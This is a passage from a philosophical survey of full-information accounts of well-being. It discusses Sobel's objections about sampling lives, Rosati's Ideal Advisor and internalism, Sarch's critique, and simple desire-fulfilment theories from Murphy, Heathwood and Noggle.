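First kisses form the shortest possible loop, because any two of them spoil each other. If ten lives each contain a different first kiss, the informed self will experience only one of them as a first kiss and get the other nine wrong, whatever order she samples the lives in. The theorist can choose the order, but that only changes which kiss the informed self gets right.

This also makes the theory's answer depend on the order in which the informed self samples the lives. She might prefer the village if she lived there first and the city if she lived there first. A theorist who chose between these orders because one gave a more sensible answer would be relying on a prior view of what is good for her. Averaging over all the orders doesn't help much, because each of the ten kisses comes first in only a tenth of them. Nine tenths of the verdicts on any given kiss would therefore come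 from someone who had not experienced it as a first kiss.

Some of Sobel's readers complain that he treats the limits of human psychology as if they applied to idealized beings. This complaint is fair when the worry is about time or memory. Ten lives of eighty years would take eight centuries, but a theorist can imagine someone who lives that long and forgets nothing. More intelligence, however, would not help the informed self have ten first kisses. She would have to experience each one as someone inexperienced, and a perfect memory would make that harder for her than it is for us.

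### Erasing the memories and giving them back

The obvious remedy is the amnesia model, in which the informed self forgets each life completely before living the next. After living them all, she regains all the memories and compares the lives. According to Muehlhauser and crazy88, Sobel presents this as the most plausible way for her to gain the experience she needs.

Campbell adopts a version of the model and compares it to dreaming. The dreamer takes the dream for reality while it lasts, then wakes and remembers it vividly, along with earlier dreams and the waking moments between them. The informed self can therefore experience a kiss as her first every time, and be shocked every time by the news from Dallas. The model also answers Loeb's worry that repeating an experience might leave her bored or bitter, since she would not remember the earlier occasions while having the experience again.

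The difficulty now arises when her memories return. Until then she knows only one life at a time, so she can't compare them. Afterwards she remembers them all, but she has to judge them from the evaluative perspective she has at that point. An evaluative perspective is the set of concerns, sensibilities and standards by which someone judges a life at a given time. As Muehlhauser and crazy88 explain the objection, suddenly remembering a life from one such perspective may be very unlike having lived it from another.

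Suppose that in one life she was devout and felt sure, when she prayed, that someone was listening. She now remembers that feeling, but she also remembers several lives in which she was sure nobody was. Whatever she now believes, she can't remember the prayers as they seemed to a woman who had never doubted. The amnesia kept her other lives from affecting her experience of the devout one, but they can still affect her memory of it.

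The theorist also has to say how the memories come back. If they come back one life at a time, the early ones may affect how she reacts to the later ones, and the problem of order returns. If they all come back at once, it is hard to say what state she would be in.

Campbell has two replies. First, he gives the informed self an idealized memory, which records how each moment felt at the time, whatever she thought of it later. Unlike ordinary memory, it would not overemphasize certain moments, such as the peak of an experience or its end. Second, he denies that she has to appreciate two lives at once to compare them. He concedes that nobody could fully appreciate a philanthropist's delight in relieving suffering and a sadist's delight in causing it at the same moment. But nobody can fully appreciate chocolate and strawberry ice cream at the same moment either, and we compare those without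 difficulty.

These replies are quite convincing for Campbell's question of how satisfying each life feels from the inside. He thinks the satisfaction is already in the experience, so the informed self only has to detect it. Anyone who had the same experiences should rank the lives in roughly the same order, and he suggests that even a laboratory rat might be able to make such comparisons by pressing levers.

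A full-information account depends on what the informed self would prefer, and she may not prefer the more satisfying life. Campbell allows that the most satisfying life open to someone might be a serial killer's, and hopes that most people's informed selves would not want such a life for them. He therefore asks the informed self to rate lives by how satisfying they are, and ignores which one she wants. His model is designed so that her ratings are evidence of a ranking that, as he recognises, would exist without her. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter to a person's well-being, could use the model to find out which life is best. It is much less useful to a subjectivist who needs the informed self's preferences to make one life better than another.

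### A mind that could not survive the process

The informed self might also go insane. She would remember many childhoods, each with its own friends and griefs, and each as the only one she had ever had. If she could not tell which family was hers, she would probably not be a good judge of which career to choose.

The natural reply is to stipulate that the informed self is sane, just as she is already stipulated to make no errors of reasoning. Muehlhauser and crazy88 point out that anyone similar enough to the actual person to set the standard for her good might be driven insane, in which case no one would meet the requirement. Similarly, if you want to know what note a wine glass would make when hit with a hammer, you can suppose that the glass is unbreakable, but then you will learn what note a different glass would make.

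This is a guess about psychology, and probably the weakest part of Sobel's case. No one has recovered ten lifetimes of memories, so we have little idea whether it would harm a person permanently or only confuse her for a while. A theorist can reduce the strain by returning her memories of two lives at a time, letting her compare them, and erasing them before the next pair. Ten lives would take 45 comparisons. This seems much easier to survive than remembering all ten lives at once, but her verdicts might be inconsistent. For example, she might prefer the village to the city, the city to the convent, and the convent to the village.

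How much a breakdown would matter depends on how the theorist uses the informed self. A theorist who treats her verdict as evidence could discard it if she had broken down, and rely on other sources. But if her verdict is supposed to constitute the person's good, and no sane version of her exists, then nothing is good or bad for that person. This can't be right, since drinking bleach would still be bad for that person.

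### An informed self who despises ordinary life

Even if she stayed sane, the informed self might conclude that her actual self would be better off dead. Muehlhauser and crazy88 compare her to someone considering life after an accident that caused severe mental damage. Such a person may be so struck by what she would lose that she can't judge the remaining life fairly. The informed self has had complete knowledge and perfect clarity of thought, and might see a return to ordinary ignorance in the same way.

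Death may sometimes be better for a person, which is consistent with the objection. The worry is that the informed self would recommend death because of the contrast between that person's life and her own condition, regardless of what the life was like for the person living it.

Railton's version of the theory provides a partial reply. Lonnie-Plus judges as someone about to be in Lonnie's place. Lonnie has never had superhuman powers and doesn't miss them, so his inability to work out the chemistry of milk gives Lonnie-Plus no reason to think Lonnie's life is wretched. The reply is only partial because Lonnie-Plus may be unable to set his own present desires aside.

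Someone could also use the theory to learn which career was better for her, even if it was unreliable about whether her life was worth living. Suppose an unbiased informed self would score three lives at 8, 6 and 3, with death at zero. If contempt lowered each life's score by ten, to −2, −4 and −7, she would prefer death to any of them but would still rank them in the right order.

Contempt is seldom spread this evenly across lives. An informed self who prized clarity of mind would probably look down on a life of dreamy contentment much more than on a life in research, and this could change how she ranked them. An investigator who suspected such a bias could check the verdict by asking the contented person whether she was glad to be alive. But a theorist who defined that person's good by the informed self's verdict could not treat her answer as a correction, because on that definition the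 verdict cannot be wrong.

### The same person at different ages

Sobel calls the remaining objection the problem of too many voices. People's evaluative perspectives change as they get older, so a person has a different informed self for each stage of her life, and these selves may give conflicting advice. The objection applies however the informed self gets her knowledge.

Campbell uses the example of Susan, whom we could idealize at five, twenty or fifty. If she had to choose between a job sailing yacht charters around the Pacific and a steady job with a pension, informed Susan at twenty might prefer the yachts and informed Susan at fifty the pension, although both would know exactly what each life would be like.

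If both informed selves have sampled every life, the older Susan knows no more than the younger, so her longer experience is no reason to let the oldest Susan decide. Susan also has more than one possible oldest self. As Campbell points out, if she is now fifty with many years ahead of her, she could become a great many different people by the end of her life, and we would have to idealize all of them and then settle their disagreements.

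Combining the verdicts requires a way to compare their strength. If informed Susan at twenty strongly prefers the yachts and informed Susan at fifty mildly prefers the pension, we would need to know whether the younger Susan's strong preference outweighs the older Susan's mild one. Muehlhauser and crazy88 note that this is the familiar problem of comparing different people's well-being, but within one life. They suggest letting the selves vote and bargain. This could give an investigator a reasonable estimate of what is good for Susan, but it would be an odd definition of it, since the result would depend on the voting rules.

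A defender might instead say that what is good for Susan at twenty is whatever her informed self at twenty would want for her, and likewise at fifty. This works well for ice cream, since it doesn't matter if she liked a different flavour thirty years ago, but badly for choosing a career, because the decision she makes at twenty determines whether she has a pension later. Under this theory, she would have two answers and no way to choose between them. Sidgwick's definition of a person's good on the whole was meant for this kind of choice.

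Finally, one could deny that fully informed Susans would disagree. Campbell expects them to agree about satisfaction, because he thinks there is a fact about how satisfying each life is. He says in a footnote that if there were no such fact, and the informed self's judgment had to establish how satisfying a life was, the problem of too many voices would return. He says he knows of no adequate solution to it. Subjectivists about well-being are in much the same position, because they hold that Susan's preferences determine which life is better for her.

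### How accurate the informed self has to be

Some of Sobel's readers think his argument's main mistake is to require an informed self who never errs, a standard they say no ethical theory could meet. A hedonist can misjudge how much she will enjoy a holiday, and someone who believes in keeping promises can forget what she promised. If the informed self may also make mistakes, she can live her lives in sequence and still produce a ranking that is mostly right, even if the first kiss feels slightly stale in nine of them.

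This is a good reply for anyone who uses the informed self as evidence, because someone with even a distorted memory of both the village and the city would know far more about them than most people do when they decide where to live.

This defence works less well for a definition, because a ranking can be mostly right only if there is something for it to be right about. When the hedonist misjudges her holiday, there is a fact about how much pleasure it gives her. On a full-information account, the correct ranking is simply the one the informed self would give. If that self can't exist, we can't explain what the imperfect ranking comes close to.

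The defender can improve on this by saying that the mistakes are about what the lives are like, a factual matter that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. A person's good could then be what she would prefer with a fairly accurate view of her options. This seems sensible and fits Sobel's own later defence of informed desire, which relies on the value of understanding one's options more accurately. But many possible selves would have a fairly accurate view, each with different small errors, and their preferences may differ.

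Alternatively, perfect information might be an ideal limit, like a frictionless surface. No such surface exists, but physicists can say how a block would slide on one because its motion approaches a definite result as friction decreases. The informed self's preferences would likewise have to settle as her information improved. On the serial model they may not, because moving one first kiss to the front of the sequence improves her view of that kiss and worsens her view of the one it replaces. The amnesia model avoids this problem only if her memories become steadily more faithful to the lives as she lived them, and whether they would is the point in dispute.

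### Lives that no one can rank

A more promising reply is that the theory doesn't have to rank every pair of lives. A definition of "tall" can be acceptable even if it leaves some people neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. Similarly, if some well-informed versions of a person would prefer life in a convent and others would prefer life on a trading floor, perhaps neither life is better for her. A defender can accept much of what Sobel says and keep the theory if they give up Rawls's assumption that a person can always compare two plans.

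Unlike most of the other replies, this one helps with the definition itself. There is no hidden ranking for the theorist to approximate.

But two lives aren't incomparable just because nobody could sample both properly. Suppose a woman's first kiss could be tender, or it could be with a drunk who laughs at her afterwards. She can't have both as her first kiss, but the tender one is clearly better for her. The theorist should therefore say that a life is better if every reasonably well-informed version of her would prefer it, whatever order she sampled the lives in. All of them would presumably choose the tender kiss. Sobel's argument would then make lives incomparable only where the distortion was large enough to reverse a preference. Nobody knows how common such reversals would be, but they seem more likely between life in a convent and life on a trading floor than between two first kisses.

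Incomparable lives are different from equally good ones. If the convent and the trading floor were exactly equal for her, slightly better food would make the convent the better choice. If they are incomparable, she may still be unable to rank them after the food improves. This difference affects Campbell's proposal to rank lives by comparing them two at a time.

In his scheme, a life gets two points for each comparison it wins and none for each it loses. If the informed self can't confidently tell which of two lives is more satisfying after repeated exposure, she calls them roughly equal and each gets one point. Suppose she can't separate X from Y or Y from Z, but she is certain that X is more satisfying than Z. X then scores three points, Y two and Z one, which ranks X above Y and Y above Z even though she couldn't separate either pair directly. If every life has a definite level of satisfaction,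 and she misses only differences below some fixed size, a less satisfying life can never outscore a more satisfying one. This is because any life that clearly loses to the less satisfying of two lives will also clearly lose to the other.

The same scores mislead if the lives are incomparable. Suppose she can't rank life in the convent against life on the trading floor, and adding a small drawback to either one doesn't change this. The table shows what happens when the list also includes a slightly worse version of one of them.

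| Third life on the list | Convent | Trading floor | Third life |
|---|---|---|---|
| The convent with worse food | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| The trading floor with a longer commute | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The convent wins in the first case only because it also beats a convent with worse food. Putting every possible life on the list does not solve the problem. If the list contains *k* slightly worse versions of the convent and *m* slightly worse versions of the trading floor, the convent scores 1 + 2*k* + *m* and the trading floor scores 1 + *k* + 2*m*. The convent wins whenever *k* is greater than *m*, so what is good for her would depend on how many ways there are to make convent life slightly worse.

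Campbell can avoid this result because he assumes that all lives fall on a single scale of satisfaction. A theorist who defines well-being by informed preference has no such scale and would do better to leave the two lives unranked. Even when a person's informed selves agree on how to rank two lives, the theorist has to explain why their agreement should settle what is good for someone who has lived only one life and may have very different concerns.

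## Rosati's question whether the informed person is still you, 1995

Even if Sobel was wrong, and a person's informed self could know every life open to her, she might still wonder why its wishes should settle what is good for her. Rosati took up this question in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), where she calls the informed self an Ideal Advisor. She argues that even if an Ideal Advisor were possible, its wishes might carry no authority for the person it advises, and that for some choices there could be no such advisor.

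### Why the advice has to matter to the person

Rosati's argument about authority relies on internalism about a person's good. On this view, something can be good for a person only if she is able to care about it, because her good can't be completely alien to her. If a man would never take an interest in chess, however well he understood the game, it seems strange to say that playing it would be good for him.

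It is harder to say exactly what internalists should require. Rosati takes up this question in a second paper, *Internalism and the Good for a Person* (1996), and Sarch reviews the versions of the requirement she considers in *On the Objectivity of Welfare* (2009). Requiring only that the person could care about something under some conditions is too weak. A man who cares nothing for money might come to love it after a lobotomy, but that hardly makes money good for him now. Counting only what he can care about as he is would be too strict, since a severely depressed man may be unable to care about seeing his friends, and seeing them may still be good for him.

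So the internalist has to ask what someone would care about under suitable conditions, and then say which conditions are suitable. Rosati leaves this to the person herself, provided that she is in a fit state to judge. On Rosati's preferred version, two-tier internalism, something can be good for a person only if she would care about it for her actual self under certain conditions, and if, when thinking clearly, she would care about what she would want under those conditions. Thinking clearly means being awake, sober, calm and rational, and not overlooking readily available information. This rules out what she would want if a cult had indoctrinated her, because she wouldn't care about that when thinking clearly.

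A full-information account passes Rosati's test only if people who are thinking clearly would care what their fully informed selves wanted for them. In her 1995 paper, which Shemmer quotes, she says that news that you would want X "will have pull for you, even if X itself still fails to move you". Lonnie, Railton's dehydrated traveller, would probably feel this pull. He might still crave milk after hearing that Lonnie-Plus wants him to have clear fluids, but he would at least hesitate, since Lonnie-Plus is much like him but knows more about his stomach.

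### How information changes the advisor

Lonnie lacks only a few facts. Building on Rosati's work, Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, describes a series of people who need more and more correction. Dave, who is lonely and has never thought of getting a cat, only needs to be told that cats are good company. Someone who has never been to the opera needs to experience it, and may need some training before he can enjoy it. A man who is too shy to enjoy stand-up comedy, but would love it if he overcame his shyness, needs a somewhat different character.

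Each correction seems reasonable given the one before, but by the end the theorist is asking what someone would want if he had a different education and temperament.

One of Rosati's examples is a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. She may know that this makes them uncomfortable, but an Ideal Advisor has to grasp their discomfort imaginatively as well as intellectually. Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's paper, explains that this means empathising with them. If the woman has no empathy, her advisor has an emotional capacity that she lacks. The advisor may want her to be more tactful, and she may not care. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and learns that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of himself wants him to order chocolate pie.

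The comparison is a little unfair to Railton, whose advisor puts itself in the actual person's position and so would not order chocolate for someone who hates it. The advisor might still recommend tact, because the woman's friends will otherwise stop calling and she presumably cares about that. The case is harder if she has plenty of company and her friendships lack only a closeness she can't imagine. Her advisor can imagine it and thinks it well worth having, but after calmly considering this, she still doesn't see what she would gain.

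Empathy is also a favorable example, since most people approve of it. To know fully what it is like to enjoy cruelty, an advisor would presumably have to enjoy cruelty too. Shemmer reports Rosati's worry that becoming fully informed would change someone so much that we couldn't be sure she hadn't acquired repugnant traits.

A theorist might allow the advisor only the right traits, but it is hard to say which those are. Noggle remarks that if he became more spiritual, a life of asceticism and meditation might appeal to him, whereas if he became more worldly, he might want to leave philosophy for an MBA. Truth is a neutral standard for beliefs, but there seems to be no equally neutral standard for character. If the theorist chooses the traits that would help Noggle see what is good for him, she assumes she already knows what that is.

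### Whether the advisor has to be you

According to Rosati, someone who dislikes her advisor's verdict can object that the fully informed person is "not really her". Rosati doesn't rest her case on personal identity (what makes someone the same person over time), although the objection sounds like a claim about it. She accepts that the advisor need not be the same person in the ordinary sense. The advisor's reactions can have authority as long as the informed standpoint "speaks to those concerns that led us to seek" it.

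This is a large concession, and Shemmer thinks Rosati is unsure how strong her objection is. People often look for advice because they suspect they are missing something. A lawyer thinking of becoming a teacher would be glad to hear from anyone who had done both jobs, and he wouldn't mind that the adviser was someone else.

The lawyer listens to the informant because she probably knows what the two jobs are like, which is a good reason to treat her preference as evidence. But it would be odd if a well-informed stranger's preference for teaching made teaching good for him. So a theorist who defines the lawyer's good by his informed self's preferences still has to explain in what sense those preferences are his.

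People sometimes seek advice because they want to know what kind of person to be, not just because they are ignorant. According to Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (1997), Rosati thinks full-information theorists can't deal with this question properly because they identify a person with her current motivations, which may conflict with her ideals. A coward who admires courage, for example, may not want to know what a better-informed coward would do.

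### "So what?"

Mark Johnston makes a related point about theories like Lewis's in his part of the 1989 symposium with Smith and Lewis. He imagines someone who learns that an ideal observer would evaluate something differently. In a passage that Noggle quotes, Johnston says that this person could answer "So what?" "without showing any contempt for reason or value". The person could coherently think that he had no reason to get into the ideal condition or to revise his values to match.

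This answer can be coherent even if the ideal verdict does determine what is good for a person, just as people can coherently wonder whether water is H₂O, although it is. A theorist can make this reply if they don't claim to be reporting what the words "good for me" mean. But Rosati's test is whether people who are thinking clearly would care about the verdict, and Johnston's case suggests that some would not.

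Whether it matters to a person what she would want under ideal conditions seems to depend largely on how far those conditions are from her own. Hardly anyone would answer "So what?" if told that she wouldn't want a drink if she knew it was bleach. That answer would be much more natural if she were told that she would prefer to be a hermit after living ten thousand other lives.

Norlin says that whether real people would care what their advisors wanted is an empirical question, and he doesn't pursue it. If it is, the answer probably varies, since some people would be fascinated by the opinions of an all-knowing version of themselves and others would find the idea creepy. By Rosati's test, a full-information account might then be acceptable only for those who were fascinated, which is awkward for a general theory of well-being.

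Noggle considers the reply that this argument takes the advisor too literally, since the advisor may only be a vivid way of talking about corrected desires. He answers that the corrected desires would still depend on personality traits, experiences and an outlook that the actual person doesn't have, and these are a large part of who someone is.

Noggle suspects that theorists have relied too heavily on a comparison with belief. Ideal conditions for forming beliefs can remove everything peculiar to one person's point of view, because the truth is the same for everyone. But what makes people well off can differ from person to person, so a theory of well-being has to preserve something of each person's point of view. His remedy depends on a theory of which concerns make someone the person she is.

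### A life of sympathy or a life of obtuseness

So far, Rosati has allowed that an Ideal Advisor could exist. She now argues that it could not, at least for some choices. She begins with a contrasting case that presents no special difficulty, the choice between licorice and peach ice cream. Eating one flavour doesn't give someone different tastes from those she would have had if she had eaten the other, so the advisor can try both and say which it prefers.

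Suppose a woman is choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of resolute obtuseness. Each life develops some of her sensibilities and stifles others. In the sympathetic life, a friend's bad news spoils her afternoon, and she wouldn't want to be someone who could ignore it. In the obtuse life, she hears the same news, has a pleasant afternoon anyway, and doesn't feel that anything is missing. An advisor with strong sympathies can't fully appreciate the pleasant afternoon because she keeps thinking about the friend, while an advisor without them can't see why anyone would choose to have the afternoon spoiled.

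The advisor would therefore have to be one kind of person to appreciate sympathy and another to appreciate obtuseness. It might prefer whichever trait it had at the time, but that preference would only reflect its current character. To compare the lives fairly, it would need a standpoint of its own. Rosati thinks an advisor adaptable enough to appreciate both lives fully would have no independent personality from which to prefer either.

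This difficulty would remain even if the amnesia model gave the informed self an accurate impression of every life. Someone would still have to compare the lives, and Rosati's argument leaves it unclear what that person would be like.

The simplest answer is to give the advisor the actual woman's personality when it compares the two lives, so that if she is fairly sympathetic, it judges them as a fairly sympathetic person would. But this also brings back the limitations of her character. Theorists moved beyond her present character because it might prevent her from appreciating things that would be good for her, as shyness did for the man who would have loved comedy.

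A defender might also point to novelists such as George Eliot, who could imagine both the warm-hearted Dorothea Brooke and the self-absorbed Rosamond Vincy without losing her own opinion of either. This suggests that someone can understand conflicting characters from one stable standpoint. Rosati could reply that Eliot does not fully understand what it would be like to live contentedly as Rosamond, and that a full-information account requires full understanding. That seems right, but it also suggests that the argument would be much less of a problem for a theorist who required only a good novelist's understanding.

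### Difficult to imagine, or impossible?

Norlin thinks Rosati hasn't shown that an Ideal Advisor is impossible and can only insist that trying to imagine one leads to vexing problems. The criticism is fair. As he presents it, her argument concerns what a normal person would need to appreciate each life, and an Ideal Advisor is far from normal. Such a being could, without obvious contradiction, fully understand both sympathy and obtuseness and have a settled preference for sympathy.

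But an advisor that has the same understanding and prefers obtuseness isn't obviously contradictory either. Both are fully informed, so the theorist needs another reason to treat one of them as the woman's own informed self. Norlin's criticism may therefore leave an Ideal Advisor possible without showing that there is one thing it would advise.

Norlin also argues that Rosati's objections apply to fewer accounts than they seem to. On a standard account of colour, a thing is yellow if it would look yellow to a certain kind of person under certain conditions. Similarly, one might say a thing is good for someone if it would look good to her when she was well informed. Rosati's objections apply only to accounts on which being well informed means knowing everything about one's options. Norlin suggests that she might accept an account that required only what the person is capable of knowing. He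 points out that her own statement of internalism refers to someone free of emotional distress and aware of the available information, a much less demanding condition.

He was probably too optimistic about what Rosati would accept. In a later reply to the philosopher Jan Narveson, she wrote that there are "pretty conclusive reasons" to reject any desire theory of welfare.

The proposal also depends on what it means for a person to be capable of knowing something. If the tactless woman can't know what closer friendships are like because she has no empathy, the account of her good leaves those friendships out. But perhaps she could acquire empathy with ten years of effort. If so, she is in a sense capable of knowing what they are like, and an advisor with that knowledge would again have a character that she lacks.

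### Ideals and memories

Beaulieu defends full-information accounts in a master's thesis at the University of Manitoba. He treats a person's ideals as part of her motivations. A coward's admiration for courage, for example, already moves him a little, even if fear usually moves him more, so his informed self would start with the admiration as well as the fear. In reply to the worry that full information would change a person's motivations, he argues that the changes would be beneficial.

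His point about ideals helps if the tactless woman wishes she were a better friend. She then has a reason to listen to her advisor, whose empathy is something she already wanted for herself. It may even help with the choice between sympathy and obtuseness, since her ideals could give the advisor a basis for preferring one life over the other. But if she has no relevant ideals, she has no more reason to listen than before, and any she does have may come from ignorance. For example, she might admire people who never show their feelings only because she has never lived with one.

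It is less clear what the theorist gains by calling the changes beneficial. If "beneficial" means good for the person, the account is circular. It could instead mean that she would welcome the changes by the standard of her present ideals, which avoids the circularity, but she would surely not welcome all of them. Few people would want to acquire a taste for cruelty to understand what it is like.

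Memory might also connect the advisor to the person. An advisor who remembered being tactless would remember why the remarks had seemed funny, or at least harmless. This would probably make its advice more considerate. But remembering a concern is different from still having it. Someone who gave up smoking years ago may remember well how much she wanted a cigarette and have no sympathy for people who want one now.

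### Five arguments for internalism

Unlike Norlin and Beaulieu, Sarch (2010) rejects the requirement that a person be able to care about what is good for her. In *Internalism about a person's good*, he finds five arguments for it in Rosati's 1996 paper and thinks they all fail.

One argument is that people who sincerely judge something to be good for them normally have some inclination to pursue it, and Rosati suggests that internalism would help to explain this. Sarch replies that people are often wrong about what is good for them, and their mistaken judgments move them too. A man who wrongly believes that cold baths are good for him still gets into the bath. Internalism limits only what really is good for him, so it can't explain why he acts on a false belief about it. This seems to me Sarch's strongest reply.

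Rosati also argues that nothing could have value in a world without creatures to whom things could matter. She infers that being good for a person must be a matter of what would motivate her, since the main alternative is a non-natural property of the kind the philosopher G. E. Moore believed in. Sarch points out that there would be no salami without creatures who make sausages, yet nobody concludes that being salami is a matter of motivation. A person's good might depend on natural facts about the characteristic capacities of her species, rather than on facts about what she wants.

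Suppose a woman could not care about something under any conditions, and concludes that it isn't good for her. Rosati also thinks we have no idea what evidence could show that she is wrong. Sarch answers that this confuses having evidence with convincing the woman. Perhaps nobody could convince her, but a claim can be true even if a particular person will never believe it.

Rosati also takes an argument from Velleman, that people ought to care about their own good and that nobody can be obligated to care about something she can't care about. Sarch's counterexample is Jack, who promises his girlfriend to care more about opera although he can't. Sarch thinks the promise still gives Jack some obligation to care, but many people would deny this. Sarch is more convincing when he makes the familiar observation that people who strive for happiness often fail to get it. If caring about something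 would prevent you from getting it, it could be good for you even though, for your own sake, you ought not to care about it.

Sarch thinks the argument from autonomy is the most likely to succeed. It holds that a person's good must suit her nature, which includes the capacity to govern herself by reason, and that something she couldn't care about could play no part in how she governs herself. Sarch responds with the case of Mark, who loves torturing small animals and whom no therapy or drug can cure. Mark would be better off without this pleasure, although giving it up wouldn't suit his nature. The case is not very convincing, because Rosati is concerned with Mark's nature as someone who can govern himself, not with his particular tastes. Mark could well wish to be rid of a habit that keeps getting him into trouble.

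Sarch also argues that two-tier internalism is false, because no substantive theory of well-being is consistent with it. The conflict is clearest for objective theories, on which things can be good for people regardless of their attitudes. If money were the only thing that was good for people, it would be good even for someone who didn't care about it at all. Theories based on people's attitudes can also conflict with two-tier internalism. On a full-information account, closer friendships could be good for the tactless woman even if, thinking clearly, she didn't care what her informed self wanted.

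One could try to avoid the conflict by turning Rosati's two requirements into a theory. A person's good would then be whatever she would care about under the conditions that she herself, when thinking clearly, regards as authoritative. Two of Sarch's cases raise problems for this theory. Someone who has never considered which conditions are authoritative might regard none of them as authoritative, so nothing would be good for her. Someone else might be convinced that fasting for ten days gives people a special insight, so her good would depend on what she wanted while delirious with hunger. Sarch regards these as technical problems that more work could probably solve, but they look more serious because they arise from letting the person choose the conditions, which was Rosati's way of ensuring they weren't alien to her.

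### What remains without internalism

If Sarch is right, the tactless woman's indifference doesn't show that the theory is wrong about her. Closer friendships could be good for her even if she never came to care about them or about her advisor's opinion. A theorist who accepts this can also admit that people may answer "So what?" to their ideal advisor's verdict, but deny that this response matters.

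But subjectivists have a reason to worry about the advisor's character that doesn't depend on internalism. Sarch quotes the philosopher L. W. Sumner, who says a subjective theory makes your well-being depend on "your own concerns". This is a claim about what makes things good for you, and it leaves open whether you will always be moved to pursue them. A subjectivist can therefore allow that someone might be indifferent to her own good, but still has to show that the concerns that determine it are her own. This is doubtful if the advisor acquired its sympathies and tastes while becoming informed.

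Shemmer develops a similar objection without assuming internalism. He imagines an informed self that undergoes a religious conversion, which its information permits but doesn't require, and then wants the actual person to convert too. The actual person can reasonably refuse, even knowing this, because nothing the informed self has learned shows that refusing would be a mistake.

The choice between sympathy and obtuseness also remains as difficult as before, because that argument is about whether the advisor would have any definite preference, not whether anyone would care about that preference.

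Giving up internalism would also remove one of the main reasons for basing well-being on desires. If things can be good for people who could never care about them, a theorist might as well say that friendship and knowledge are good for everyone and drop the advisor. A theorist who wants to keep the connection with a person's own desires would probably do better to make the advisor more like that person, which may mean giving the advisor less knowledge.

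## Attempts to repair the theory by asking for less, 1997 to 2011

The simplest repair is to remove the advisor from the theory. Sobel's and Rosati's objections are about a fully informed self, so they don't apply to a theory that relies only on people's actual desires. Murphy defends such a theory in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (1999). Noggle thinks people's desires do need correcting, but wants to stop before the corrections turn the person into someone else. Shemmer keeps the fully informed self and asks what advice it could reasonably give.

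### Counting only the desires people have

Philosophers usually give two reasons for adding knowledge to a desire theory. People want some things only because they believe something false, and fail to want others because they don't know something true. Murphy rejects both reasons and argues that philosophers have no principled basis for moving from the simple theory to one that adds knowledge.

The glass of bleach is not much of a problem for the simple theory, because the theory can count only basic desires, which are desires for things people want for their own sake. Nor is the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a man about to drink a glass of petrol that he thinks is gin. The petrol satisfies none of his basic desires, because it gives him neither the gin nor the pleasant evening he hoped the gin would bring.

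Some mistaken choices do satisfy a basic desire, as eating the cherry pie would. Heathwood (2005) makes his answer to such cases more exact in *The Problem of Defective Desires*. On his view, the value of a person's life is the sum of her satisfied desires minus her frustrated ones, each weighted by its intensity. His example is a thirsty person who wants to drink from a river without knowing that it is polluted.

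Suppose the drinker's desire to quench his thirst has an intensity of 6, and the illness would frustrate other desires with a total intensity of 12. If he drinks, his day is worth 6 − 12, or −6. If he puts up with the thirst, it is worth −6 + 12, or 6. So he is better off not drinking, although quenching his thirst is good in itself. Heathwood supports the claim that it is good in itself by comparing only the first few minutes, before the illness starts, when the person who drinks does seem to be better off.

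Heathwood also answers one of Sidgwick's reasons for preferring informed desires, which is that the things we want most are often like Dead Sea apples, which turn to ashes in the mouth. Heathwood replies that a desire counts as satisfied only if the person still has it when they get what they wanted. Suppose a sleepless viewer orders a vacuum-powered haircutting machine from a late-night advertisement. If he no longer wants it when it arrives, getting it does not benefit him, but Heathwood thinks it does if he is still pleased with it.

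A more recent account of desire might help with mistakes like the one about the petrol. Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting what you want*, argue that someone who wants to drink milk doesn't get what she wants by drinking spoiled milk, although it is milk. If they are right, some desires that seem to lead people astray were never satisfied. But a theorist then has to explain why spoiled milk doesn't satisfy the desire. If the explanation is that she would have refused it had she known, the simple theory relies on informed desires. To avoid this, the theorist needs to show that her desire already excluded spoiled milk.

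### Desires a person doesn't have yet

Missing desires are harder for the simple theory. Dave, the lonely man who has never thought of getting a cat, has no desire for one, but a cat would improve his life. The simple theorist can answer that Dave wants companionship and a cat would provide it. Noggle, who associates this line of thought with Murphy, turns it into the principle that a person who wants something benefits from getting it or anything tantamount to it, such as an instance of it or something that reliably causes it.

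Noggle argues that this still relies on hypothetical desires. Whether people want something depends on how they think of it. A woman who wants to see Venus but doesn't know that it is the morning star may be annoyed if you wake her at dawn to see the morning star. Similarly, Dave's desire for companionship isn't a desire for a cat. In Noggle's view, we count the cat as satisfying that desire only because Dave would want a cat if he knew what cats were like.

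This objection seems too quick. The simple theorist only has to say that Dave wanted companionship, not that he wanted a cat. With the cat on his lap, he has what he wanted under the description he had in mind. The woman at the window has likewise seen Venus, even if she complains afterward.

Noggle is more persuasive when he asks how much could count as tantamount to what someone wants. Opera might satisfy a man's desire for good music, but only after he had learned to appreciate it. If opera plus a musical education counts, then options that require other large changes in the person seem to count too. Suppose someone wants a minor political career. He could have one by converting to extreme racism, joining the Ku Klux Klan and rising through its ranks. The principle seems to imply that doing this would benefit anyone with modest political ambitions.

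A defender could use Heathwood's distinction and say that the career would be good in one respect but bad overall, because the man also wants decent friends and a clear conscience. But the conversion might remove those desires. If only the desires a person has at the time count, he loses nothing by failing to satisfy the ones he has given up. A simple theory can therefore correct a mistaken choice of drink quite well, but it provides little basis for objecting to a change that replaces a person's desires with ones that are easier to satisfy.

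In his later book *Natural Law and Practical Rationality*, Murphy presents the simple theory as the best version of what he calls strong subjectivism, then argues against strong subjectivism and for an objective account of well-being.

A less drastic option is to require only as much information as a sensible person would want before making up her mind. Tiberius (1997), in *Full Information and Ideal Deliberation*, asks what standards govern good deliberation about important choices, such as whether to marry, go to law school or take in parents who need care. Someone facing such a choice can't sample every life open to her, so she needs to know when she has learned enough to decide. But a standard for deliberating well doesn't by itself define a person's good, because a woman could think carefully about law school and still choose a career that made her miserable. If her good were whatever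 she wanted after careful thought, it would be hard to say what had gone wrong.

### From a cat allergy to an ideal observer

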